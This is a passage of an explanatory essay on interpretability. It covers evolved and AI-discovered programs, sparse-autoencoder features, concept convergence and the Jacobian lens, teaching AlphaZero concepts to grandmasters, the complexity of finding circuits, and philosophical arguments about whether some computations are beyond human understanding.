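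People also contribute a lot to these results. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but they too found that expert advice almost always improved the results. In one case, just telling AlphaEvolve that a better solution existed led to a better result.

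### A program that people learned from

A Nikodym set is a set of points in a grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, and then wrap around to 0. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The problem is to make the set as small as possible.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising program that builds the set from complicated curved surfaces. Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, had trouble analysing it. Georgiev and colleagues then simplified the construction by hand, using simpler surfaces and some random choices. Their version was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. It leaves out about 2.4 × p² log p of the p³ points and also works in higher dimensions. Terence Tao, one of the team, wrote a separate paper about it. The program was useful because people could find an idea in it and improve on it.

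While working on a problem related to cap sets, researchers read one of the programs FunSearch had found and noticed that it divided twelve coordinates into four groups of three and treated the coordinates within a group alike. They had not asked for this symmetry, but when they searched only for solutions that had it, they found better ones in higher dimensions.

### A program that stayed opaque

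In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard method, Best Fit, puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least room. FunSearch evolved functions that score every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) repeated one of the tests and confirmed that FunSearch's function used fewer bins than Best Fit.

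Another of these functions has only a few lines. It adds three fractions made from the bin's free space and the item's size, reverses the sign if the bin has more room than the item needs, and then subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. A programmer can follow every line but won't find a reason in the code why one bin's score should depend on the bin listed before it.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues claimed that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) tested this claim on the bin-packing functions and found that even experts could make little sense of them. It also presented simpler methods that did better on the same kinds of items, so a readable solution existed that the search had not found. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five functions written by language models on a much wider range of problems,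 and most of them did worse than simple standard methods.

### What makes a found program readable

The language used in a search determines which steps are easy to take. Evolution on Thompson's chip could use physical effects that have no name in circuit design. Python has names for many operations that people find useful, and language models tend to combine familiar ideas in code, as they do in proofs. But the bin-packing functions are also in Python, so a readable language isn't enough to make a program easy to understand.

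A penalty on length helps make programs understandable if the language already contains the right concepts. Kepler's law, for example, is short when the language includes multiplication and square roots. But in Wolfram's arrays of AND and XOR, the smallest solutions were harder to read than a larger one built by hand. A penalty on connections may be more useful. In 2013 Jeff Clune and colleagues evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an eight-pixel image. Networks selected only for performance mixed the processing of the two sides, while those also selected for fewer connections tended to develop a separate part for each side.

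Pressure for reuse can have the same effect without any penalty on size. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits of NAND gates with four inputs. Every 20 generations they switched between two goals:

- (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)
- (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

The circuits developed separate parts that computed the two XORs, because these parts remained useful after each switch of goal. Circuits evolved toward a single fixed goal mostly did not develop such parts. AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode applies a similar pressure, since one program has to work for many sizes. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted readable programs, they gave AlphaEvolve earlier solutions for small sizes only, and found that this encouraged more general ideas. Library learning, described earlier, rewards reuse directly by naming shared patterns.

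Finally, the best solution to a task may have no short description. The first report on AlphaEvolve describes how the system lowered a bound from 1.5099 to 1.5053 in a problem about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The evidence was a function made of 600 flat steps, each with its own height. A computer can easily check that these heights give the new bound, but there may be no short formula for them in any language.

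## Translating the concepts of trained networks

A trained neural network also comes from a search. It may have billions of weights, and nobody decides what the calculations between its input and its output should stand for. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, scientists in other fields lack such detailed knowledge of what they study, yet nobody can explain most of what a large network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain networks by the causal steps inside them.

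### Two overlapping sets

In 2022 Been Kim, a researcher at Google, drew the problem as two overlapping circles, one for the concepts people have (H) and one for the concepts a machine uses (M). Most research studies the overlap by looking for human concepts inside machines. Kim is more interested in M − H, the concepts only the machine has.

The standard example is the 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) says that people still don't understand the general concept behind it. But there may be no such concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman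 ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Only the third requires a concept outside H.

Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts humans and machines seem to share, such as whether a text is positive or negative, would differ on close inspection. A machine concept can match a human one in most cases but not all.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide M − H into concepts that people could acquire with effort or a good explanation, and alien concepts, which the machine uses but nobody can effectively translate into human terms. They conjecture that artificial general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. The weak version of this principle holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour, and the strong version holds that they can understand all of it,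 given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either version and leave open how to define the class of minds the principle covers. They treat the weak version as something interpretability research has to assume, since the field would be in serious trouble if it were false. The conjecture is about concepts that matter to a network's output, so counting concepts is not enough to test it. A network could contain a million alien concepts and still be easy to explain if they had little effect on its output.

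### Wolfram's cat island

Wolfram's *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (2023) tries to measure how little of a network's space people have words for. Wolfram used a program that turns captions into pictures. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step, using a network trained on billions of pictures from the web. At each step the program mixes in a list of numbers that represents the caption, which steers the result towards a picture that fits the caption.

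Although words are separate from one another, "dog" and "cat" correspond to lists of numbers, or points in a space of many dimensions, and Wolfram could generate a picture for any point on the line between them. He then did the same for points around "a cat in a party hat", in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Nearby points gave recognisable cats. Further out the cats became stranger, and beyond a certain distance nothing looked like a cat, although some pictures still included a hat.

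Wolfram calls the region with cats "cat island". He estimates that an island like this fills about 2^(−2000), or 10^(−600), of the volume of the space. He calls the region between the islands "interconcept space". Pictures there statistically resemble pictures on the web, but they show things people have no words for.

The fraction is tiny mostly because the space has 2304 dimensions. If an island is w times as wide as the whole space in every direction, its share of the volume is w^2304. This equals Wolfram's figure of 2^(−2000) when w is about 0.55. In a flat slice through its centre, the same island could cover 30% of the area. Volume also depends on the choice of coordinates, since stretching one part of the space increases that part's share of the total.

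A point outside cat island can still belong to some other concept. Wolfram sorts his random samples into kinds such as landscapes, groups of people and torsos without heads. The most common kind is a fairly uniform texture of repeated elements. "A texture of repeated dots" is a vague description, but "a cat in a party hat" also leaves out nearly everything about a particular picture. As with random strings, much of the space may contain endless variation but little hidden structure.

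The experiment shows that a network trained on human pictures and captions can easily produce things that people have no words for. People may find words for some of them later. Wolfram's example is the nested pattern, a shape that contains smaller copies of itself. Mosaic makers produced such patterns in the early 1200s, but people did not discuss them systematically until the late twentieth century, when they had the concept of a fractal.

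There is less evidence here about M − H, because a network can produce a strange picture without using any concept that corresponds to it. Wolfram also changed the network itself, which has 391 modules and nearly a billion weights. Setting all the weights in one module to zero sometimes changed only the cat's expression and sometimes produced noise. He treats the altered networks as rough models of alien minds. But nobody trained the altered networks to do anything, so we have no task for judging which of their patterns are useful.

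### Extracting features

Researchers look for the concepts a network uses in its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while processing an input. A feature is a variable in the network's calculation that corresponds to something in the input. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply match each neuron to one feature. One explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations.

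Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with these directions:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only one of the three features is present, the two activations are enough to identify it. But if all three are present to the same degree, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same activations as when none is present. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for very many directions that hardly interfere with one another.

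A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for these directions. It describes each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant, the d's are directions, and the f's measure how strongly each feature is present. No f can be negative, and most should be zero. In the basic version, training minimises

squared error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

As in symbolic regression, λ sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in this way. One was active when a text or picture referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised this feature's activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

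Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that this method assumes that features are sparse and correspond to straight directions, though people often think of it as free of human assumptions. The network described earlier that adds numbers on a 113-hour clock represents each number as an angle. An angle needs two directions together, so a list of separate directions would describe this concept badly.

Finding a direction that goes with a property is only the first step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

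- Information: one can tell from the pattern whether the input has the property.
- Use: removing this information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: putting the pattern where it doesn't belong makes the network treat the input as having the property.

For instance, if a pattern represents "this text is in French", inserting it while the network processes English text should make a French continuation more likely. A pattern that meets only the first condition may be one that people can detect but the network doesn't use.

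### Where labels fail

Since nobody can study millions of features by hand, researchers have language models label them. One model receives passages in which a feature is strongly active and proposes a description. Another model uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages, and researchers score the description by how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity.

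In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI generated and scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in one part of the language model GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested some of the most confident descriptions more strictly. They found many errors, and little evidence that the neurons affected the model's output in the ways their descriptions implied.

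Features from sparse autoencoders are usually easier to label than neurons, but they don't always activate when their labels suggest they should. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described features that seemed to detect the first letter of a word but unexpectedly missed some words. A feature for "starts with S" might be inactive for "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate the feature most strongly would not notice the missed words.

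The list of features also depends on the researcher's choices. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues used a small autoencoder to break down the features of a larger one. A feature for Einstein split into pieces such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither list is the true one, so the network has no definite number of concepts. The same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting values. In one test with 131,000 features, only about 30% appeared in both versions.

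Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the method to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The features got label scores similar to those of features from trained models. Some readable features must therefore come from patterns in the text, so a good score doesn't show that the network has learned the concept in the label.

These failures make alien concepts harder to identify. A feature that nobody can label might be an alien concept, but it might equally be a fragment that another random start would not have produced. A familiar label can also make a concept seem more familiar than it is. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017, which tracked fairly well whether a text was positive. They suggest labelling it "sentiment_M" to remind readers that it is the machine's version of the concept.

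How much error is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A rough label may be enough to steer a model towards positive reviews, but it would not be enough to guarantee that the model never does a particular thing.

### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

There would be less to translate if different networks and people tended to arrive at the same concepts. Chess provides some of the best evidence that this happens. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and its activations. An earlier version of the paper (2021) reports that many of these concepts became detectable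 around the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing quickly. The overlap can't come from copying people, but it may arise because the rules of chess reward certain concepts, such as king safety. The matches mainly establish that the information is present, which is Harding's first condition.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks should come to represent the world in similar ways as they get better at modelling either pictures or texts, because both are traces of the same world. To test this, they took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. They then counted how many of these captions belonged to the ten pictures. The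 overlap was larger for better language models.

The best overlap was about 16%, or between one and two of the ten neighbours. Two unrelated lists would be expected to overlap by 10 out of 1,023, or about 1%. The networks therefore share some neighbours, but most are different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise. The result also depends on the collection of pictures. Among a thousand varied pictures, a dog's nearest neighbours may just be the other dogs, while among millions, networks would have to make the same, much finer distinctions to list the same neighbours.

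Tests since then have had mixed results. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues built a translator between the representations that different language models give to texts. They trained it without specifying which representations belonged to the same text, which would be impossible if the spaces had unrelated shapes. But those models had learned from similar kinds of text. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when their representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

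None of these tests compares a network with people. In 2025, Florian Mahner and colleagues compared how people and image-recognition networks choose the odd one out of three pictures. People's choices depended mostly on what the objects were, such as animals or tools. The networks' choices depended much more on visual properties such as shape and texture, even when they matched people's choices.

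Networks can also produce nearly identical output while working very differently inside. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues examined small networks that draw pictures. People had bred some of them on a website by repeatedly choosing pictures they liked. In the network that draws a skull, changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. They then trained another network in the usual way to draw the same skull. Its output was almost the same, but its weights had no such clear roles, and changing one distorted several parts of the picture at once. So a network's output is a poor guide to whether its concepts resemble ours, and how people search for the network matters, as it did for evolved circuits.

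The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more theoretical argument for convergence. He proposes that most minds will learn certain summaries because the structure of the world favours them. The air temperature in a room is an example, because one can measure it in many places and it contains most of the information that one part of the air provides about another. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that parts of the argument lacked proofs and that there were few experiments.

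In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem about when translation is possible. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, but use different concepts, A and B. Assume that:

1. Anyone can work out the value of A from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.
2. B covers everything the two pieces have in common, so for someone who knows B, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

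Given B, the value of A computed from X₁ is then independent of the value computed from X₂, yet the two are always equal. Two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies, so B determines A, which means that a translation from B to A exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that this holds approximately when the assumptions are nearly true.

The theorem covers concepts like temperature, which leave traces in several places, but it doesn't guarantee a translation for a concept that depends on a detail found in only one place. It also doesn't limit how long the translation is or how much work it takes. B could determine A and still leave a lot of computation to do, as Rule 30's table does with its centre column.

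Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines improve. They agree that models have become more like people as they approached human ability, but argue that superhuman machines will by definition know how to do things that people don't. This argument is incomplete, because a machine can also be superhuman by using familiar concepts to consider more moves or make fewer mistakes. They also mention adversarial examples, inputs with small, seemingly meaningless changes that cause a network to fail. People still can't explain why some of these changes have such a large effect.

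### Concepts that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) presents a method for finding the part of a language model's activity that already corresponds to words. The method, called the "Jacobian lens", measures how an activation affects the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. It does this with a Jacobian, which is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. If a pattern of activation tends to make "bridge" more likely later on, "bridge" is part of the lens's reading of that pattern, even if the model never writes the word in that case.

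*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens finds concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these representations the J-space and compare it to the global workspace, part of a theory of the brain that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. According to this theory, a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest remains automatic. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the J-space in a band of layers in the middle of the model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model and cautions that none of this shows whether a model has experiences.

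The lens avoids one weakness of automatic labels because its words come from an activation's effects rather than from another model's guess about the activation's strongest examples. If the comparison with a workspace is right, the concepts a language model uses for flexible reasoning are also the ones it can most easily report, which would lend some support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture.

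However, a method that describes activations by the words they lead to can only find concepts that have words. It would miss a concept in M − H or list a few loosely related words for it. So the results are evidence about the overlap of the two sets, but they don't show what the activity outside the J-space contains. Language models are also a favourable case, since they learn from human text and have to produce it.

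### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to enlarge the human set directly, by finding concepts in AlphaZero that chess players did not have and teaching them to four of the world's best. All four are former or current world champions. The search for concepts went as follows:

1. For a given position, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Take the one it prefers and several that it considers worse.
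2. Find a direction v in the network's activations that is at least as strong at every step of the preferred continuation as at the matching step of the worse ones.
3. Show another AI agent positions in which v plays a role. Keep v only if they help the agent to improve at such positions.
4. Keep v only if it contains information that is present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human games.

The second step has a simple mathematical form. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those of a worse one. The method minimises

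|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

The sum favours vectors with few non-zero entries, so each concept contains as little as possible beyond what is necessary. If the plan's purpose is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

To decide where to look, Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In two of the later layers, the activations for AlphaZero's games covered more independent directions. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't, though an extra direction isn't necessarily a useful concept.

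In one of the resulting puzzles, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would capture with a rook on the king's side of the board and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to start moving its pieces to the other side. This plan is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help. They then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the first version of the study, give these scores, where a correct answer is one that matches AlphaZero's choice:

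| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If each stage used a third of these, the percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. One concept was apparently not learned at all. The study compares the players with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from learning that the obvious move was usually wrong in these puzzles.

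The study is still the best evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine that outperforms them. But it can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are teachable, because the third step removed those that another AI agent could not learn from examples. The method can also find only concepts that correspond to a single direction. One of these restrictions would probably exclude an alien concept before the grandmasters saw it.

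It is also unclear how new the concepts are. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They find it hard to name the concepts without oversimplifying them, and describe the one in the queen puzzle roughly as manoeuvres that span the board. The grandmasters could predict some of AlphaZero's moves, and their comments showed that they appreciated its plans, but neither they nor the researchers have a precise account of the concepts. The players had only examples, whereas people in the earlier experiment with invented chemistry had a definition they could not have found themselves.

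### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think people and language models need new words to exchange concepts. A useful word is neither too exact nor too vague. Nobody needs a word for the precise arrangement of the chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" conveys very little. A full record of a network's calculations is likewise too exact, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to predict its moves.

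A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, the word's embedding. To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add one embedding and train only its numbers, using pairs of answers, one better than the other. They made words for two human concepts, length and diversity, which let a user control how long the model's answers are and get answers that vary more. They also made a word for what the model itself rates as a good answer. People can use this word in a request to see what kind of answer the model rates highly.

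Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even though people can already explain an unfamiliar idea in a paragraph. A paragraph is too cumbersome to use repeatedly, and words can be combined, as "house" is in "houseboat". Names in programming languages have the same benefit. But they acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A word that works for the model is a list of numbers, and people have to work out its meaning from the answers the model gives when the word is used. They also expect new words to help only with concepts just beyond what people already understand, which is why it made sense to teach AlphaZero's concepts to champions.

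Later in 2025 Hewitt, Oyvind Tafjord and colleagues asked models to explain their new words. A model described a word for incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such an explanation, the researchers put it in a request in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed even though they seemed to people unrelated to the concept. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms". They show that a translation into ordinary English can work for the model and still mean the wrong thing to a person.

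### How hard it is to find a circuit

Besides identifying features, researchers want to know which of them work together to produce a behaviour. Here, a circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, and it is sufficient for a behaviour if it produces that behaviour with all the other neurons switched off. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so researchers look for a small circuit.

A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, subsets. For inputs of a fixed number of bits, a computer could in principle try them all, so these questions are easier than those that Rice's theorem covers. The difficulty is the time it would take. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, determined how hard many such questions are for multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of network that is also a component of most language models.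 Some of their results are:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons are active for all inputs in one set and none in another? | easy |
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons for one given input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that works for every possible input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can switching off at most k neurons change the output for a given input? | NP-complete |
| How many sufficient circuits of at most k neurons are there for a given input? | #P-complete |

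"Easy" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The third question is probably harder still, because checking a proposed circuit requires confirming that it agrees with the network on every possible input, and a network with 100 binary input variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Counting circuits, a #P-complete problem, is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

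Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even in networks with few layers. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest size. Randomized methods that are right with high probability don't avoid the problem either.

Similar limits apply to finding which parts of an input determine a network's decision. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies the smallest set of input variables that fixes the output with a given probability. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of variables and α is any number above 0. Listing all d variables is already within a factor of d, so a fast method can guarantee little improvement over listing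 them all.

One weaker goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy to achieve. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that it can't do without. To find one for a given input, we put the neurons in any order and look for a number m such that keeping the first m neurons gives the right output but keeping the first m − 1 does not. Such an m exists because keeping all the neurons gives the right output and, we can assume, keeping none does not. We test the first half of the list. If it gives the right output, there is such an m in that half, and otherwise there is one in the other half. Repeating this finds m, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

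The result may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that contribute nothing. Removing neurons in a better order gives a smaller circuit, but its size isn't guaranteed. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular methods, which remove components one at a time when this has little effect, are suited to finding roughly this kind of circuit. This would explain why reported circuits often contain unnecessary parts, vary with the method's settings, and stop matching the network on inputs outside the test.

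These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against it. Questions about a single input can also be turned into logic problems for SAT solvers, programs that solve many large cases in practice even though the general problem is NP-complete. One such solver produced the proof about Pythagorean triples described earlier. Other researchers are working on automatic methods that find circuits with provable guarantees, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

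Finding a small circuit is also not enough to explain a network's behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that different methods can find different circuits for the same behaviour, and that methods that start from a known algorithm are unlikely to discover one nobody has thought of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore say that the steps of an explanation should match what happens in the network's layers, as well as giving the right output. Someone still has to say in familiar terms what each part does, and the account has to be small enough for a person to remember and work through. Hewitt and colleagues point to the worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists have mapped down to its individual connections, but the mapping did not lead them to understand how it works.

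## Whether some computations are beyond any human

Nobody has explained Rule 30's centre column, the proof of Wolfram's axiom or most of what happens inside a large network. People may just need more time, but some philosophers and scientists think human minds have limits that no amount of time would remove. Others think there are no such limits, or that the idea of them makes no sense.

### The argument from universality

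Turing wrote in 1948 that a person with paper, pencil and rubber who strictly follows instructions is in effect a universal machine. Given enough time, such a person could carry out any program, even one written by an alien. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, draws the much stronger conclusion that people can understand anything that any other mind can.

Part of Deutsch's argument in the podcast interview Patel's *David Deutsch* is about hardware. A brain can run any program, apart from limits on speed and memory, which people can overcome with the same technology that anyone else would use. Aliens might have faster computers with more memory, he says in Naval's *Deutsch Files II*, "but that's it". If they also had a special part of the brain for some insight that people lack, that part would only receive and send signals. A device that computed the same signals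 could do its job, and people could add one to their own brains.

The rest of the argument is about explanations. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If the claim is that people lack something else, he thinks it amounts to an appeal to the supernatural, because one could say the same about anything. Someone who calls a thing impossible must explain why, as logicians have done for undecidable statements.

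The argument about hardware is convincing if it concerns only what people can carry out, but carrying out a computation doesn't guarantee understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man carries out the program without understanding the conversation. Some critics reply that the man and the book together understand it, but even if that is true, the man himself doesn't. Similarly, someone who worked through AlphaZero's calculations by hand would play superb chess and might never learn why the moves were good.

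Deutsch does not equate understanding with computing. He says that if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties. Mathematicians already understand Antihydra in this way, without knowing whether it halts. But if people can understand something without computing it, and can also compute something without understanding it, then being able to run any computation is no evidence that they can understand everything. The second claim then rests on the comparison with the supernatural, which is weak because Rees suggests that an explanation exists and that some other mind could have it, and he bases this on an ordinary fact about chimpanzees.

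Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults in a literacy survey could not do tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could understand quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could, apart from people with brain damage, because they lack only knowledge and the wish to acquire it. He guessed that even an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone changed it neuron by neuron, so he is using "can" broadly. An ape changed this way would not have learned quantum theory as a student does, because a different mind would have replaced its own. If people could understand an alien theory only after similar changes, Rees could still say that people as they are now cannot understand it.

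### What computation costs

Deutsch acknowledges that some calculations would take longer than the age of the universe, but he treats speed and memory as separate from what people can understand. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that a difference in the time or memory needed can be so large that it becomes a difference in kind. He contrasts reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Computer scientists usually worry most about work that grows exponentially, for example by doubling with each symbol added to the input.

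In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The question is decidable because a machine can try every text up to that length, but for a thousand symbols this would take far longer than stars will exist. Gödel wrote that a fast method would allow machines to replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. How much mathematics people can discover therefore depends on how long the search for proofs takes, as well as on what is possible in principle.

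The time a computation takes also affects what counts as knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The next prime after it is a definite number, and a simple program would eventually find it, but nobody would call it "known". Aaronson suggests that this is because we have a fast way to write out the digits of 2^k − 1 for any k, but no method that is both fast and certain to find the next prime. Similarly, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but could not say what the prime factors of 1591 are, even though both questions concern the same fact. He concludes that much knowledge consists of having a method that answers a family of questions in a reasonable time.

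By this standard, people know far more about Rule 90 than about Rule 30. Rule 90's shortcut gives any cell in row 10²⁰ from two binary numbers of fewer than 70 digits, while running Rule 30 that far takes about 10⁴⁰ cell updates. A computer making a billion billion updates a second would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe to finish. Rule 30's table determines the colours of all those cells, but people don't know them in any useful sense.

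Efficiency also matters to Searle's story. Aaronson points out that a computer could hold any conversation of limited length by using a table with a reply for every possible conversation history. The table would be finite but far too large for the observable universe. Some of Searle's critics say that his rule book seems mindless because people imagine something like this table, whereas a program small and fast enough to exist would need abstract concepts and an ability to reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but does not commit to the view that efficiency makes a program conscious. The man in the room could still follow an efficient program just as blindly.

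A problem that takes a lot of computation isn't necessarily harder for people than for other minds. Aaronson stresses that when computer scientists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that it is at least as hard for people as for computers. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, an alien would have to run it too. People even have an advantage in some cases. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons don't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each, but large classes of algorithms take exponential time to prove this when it is written as a formula in logic. The concept of counting lets people skip almost all of that work. Nobody has shown that efficient programs can't find such concepts, or that people can find all of them.

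### Concepts that a mind cannot form

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure". A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to an understanding of it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had made a similar distinction in the 1970s between problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which they can't. He argues that what gives an organism its abilities also limits it. The genes that make an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and whatever lets children learn a human language so quickly may make other kinds of thought impossible for them.

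McGinn thinks that a natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot form a concept of it. In his view, studying the brain reveals only more physical facts. As David de Léon explains McGinn's view, looking inward reveals conscious states but not how they depend on the brain. It also gives people concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves, so a blind person cannot fully grasp the concept of a visual experience. The philosopher Jerry Fodor sums up the possibility as people being "smart in the wrong way" in his London Review of Books article *Too hard for our kind of mind*.

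The limits of other animals make closure plausible. Chomsky says that a rat can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime number. No amount of training would help, because the rat cannot form the concept of a prime. Human brains also evolved for particular ways of life, so it would be surprising if people alone had no such limits. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel gives the example of people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot understand general relativity. If everyone were like this, the theory would still be true, but nobody could conceive of it.

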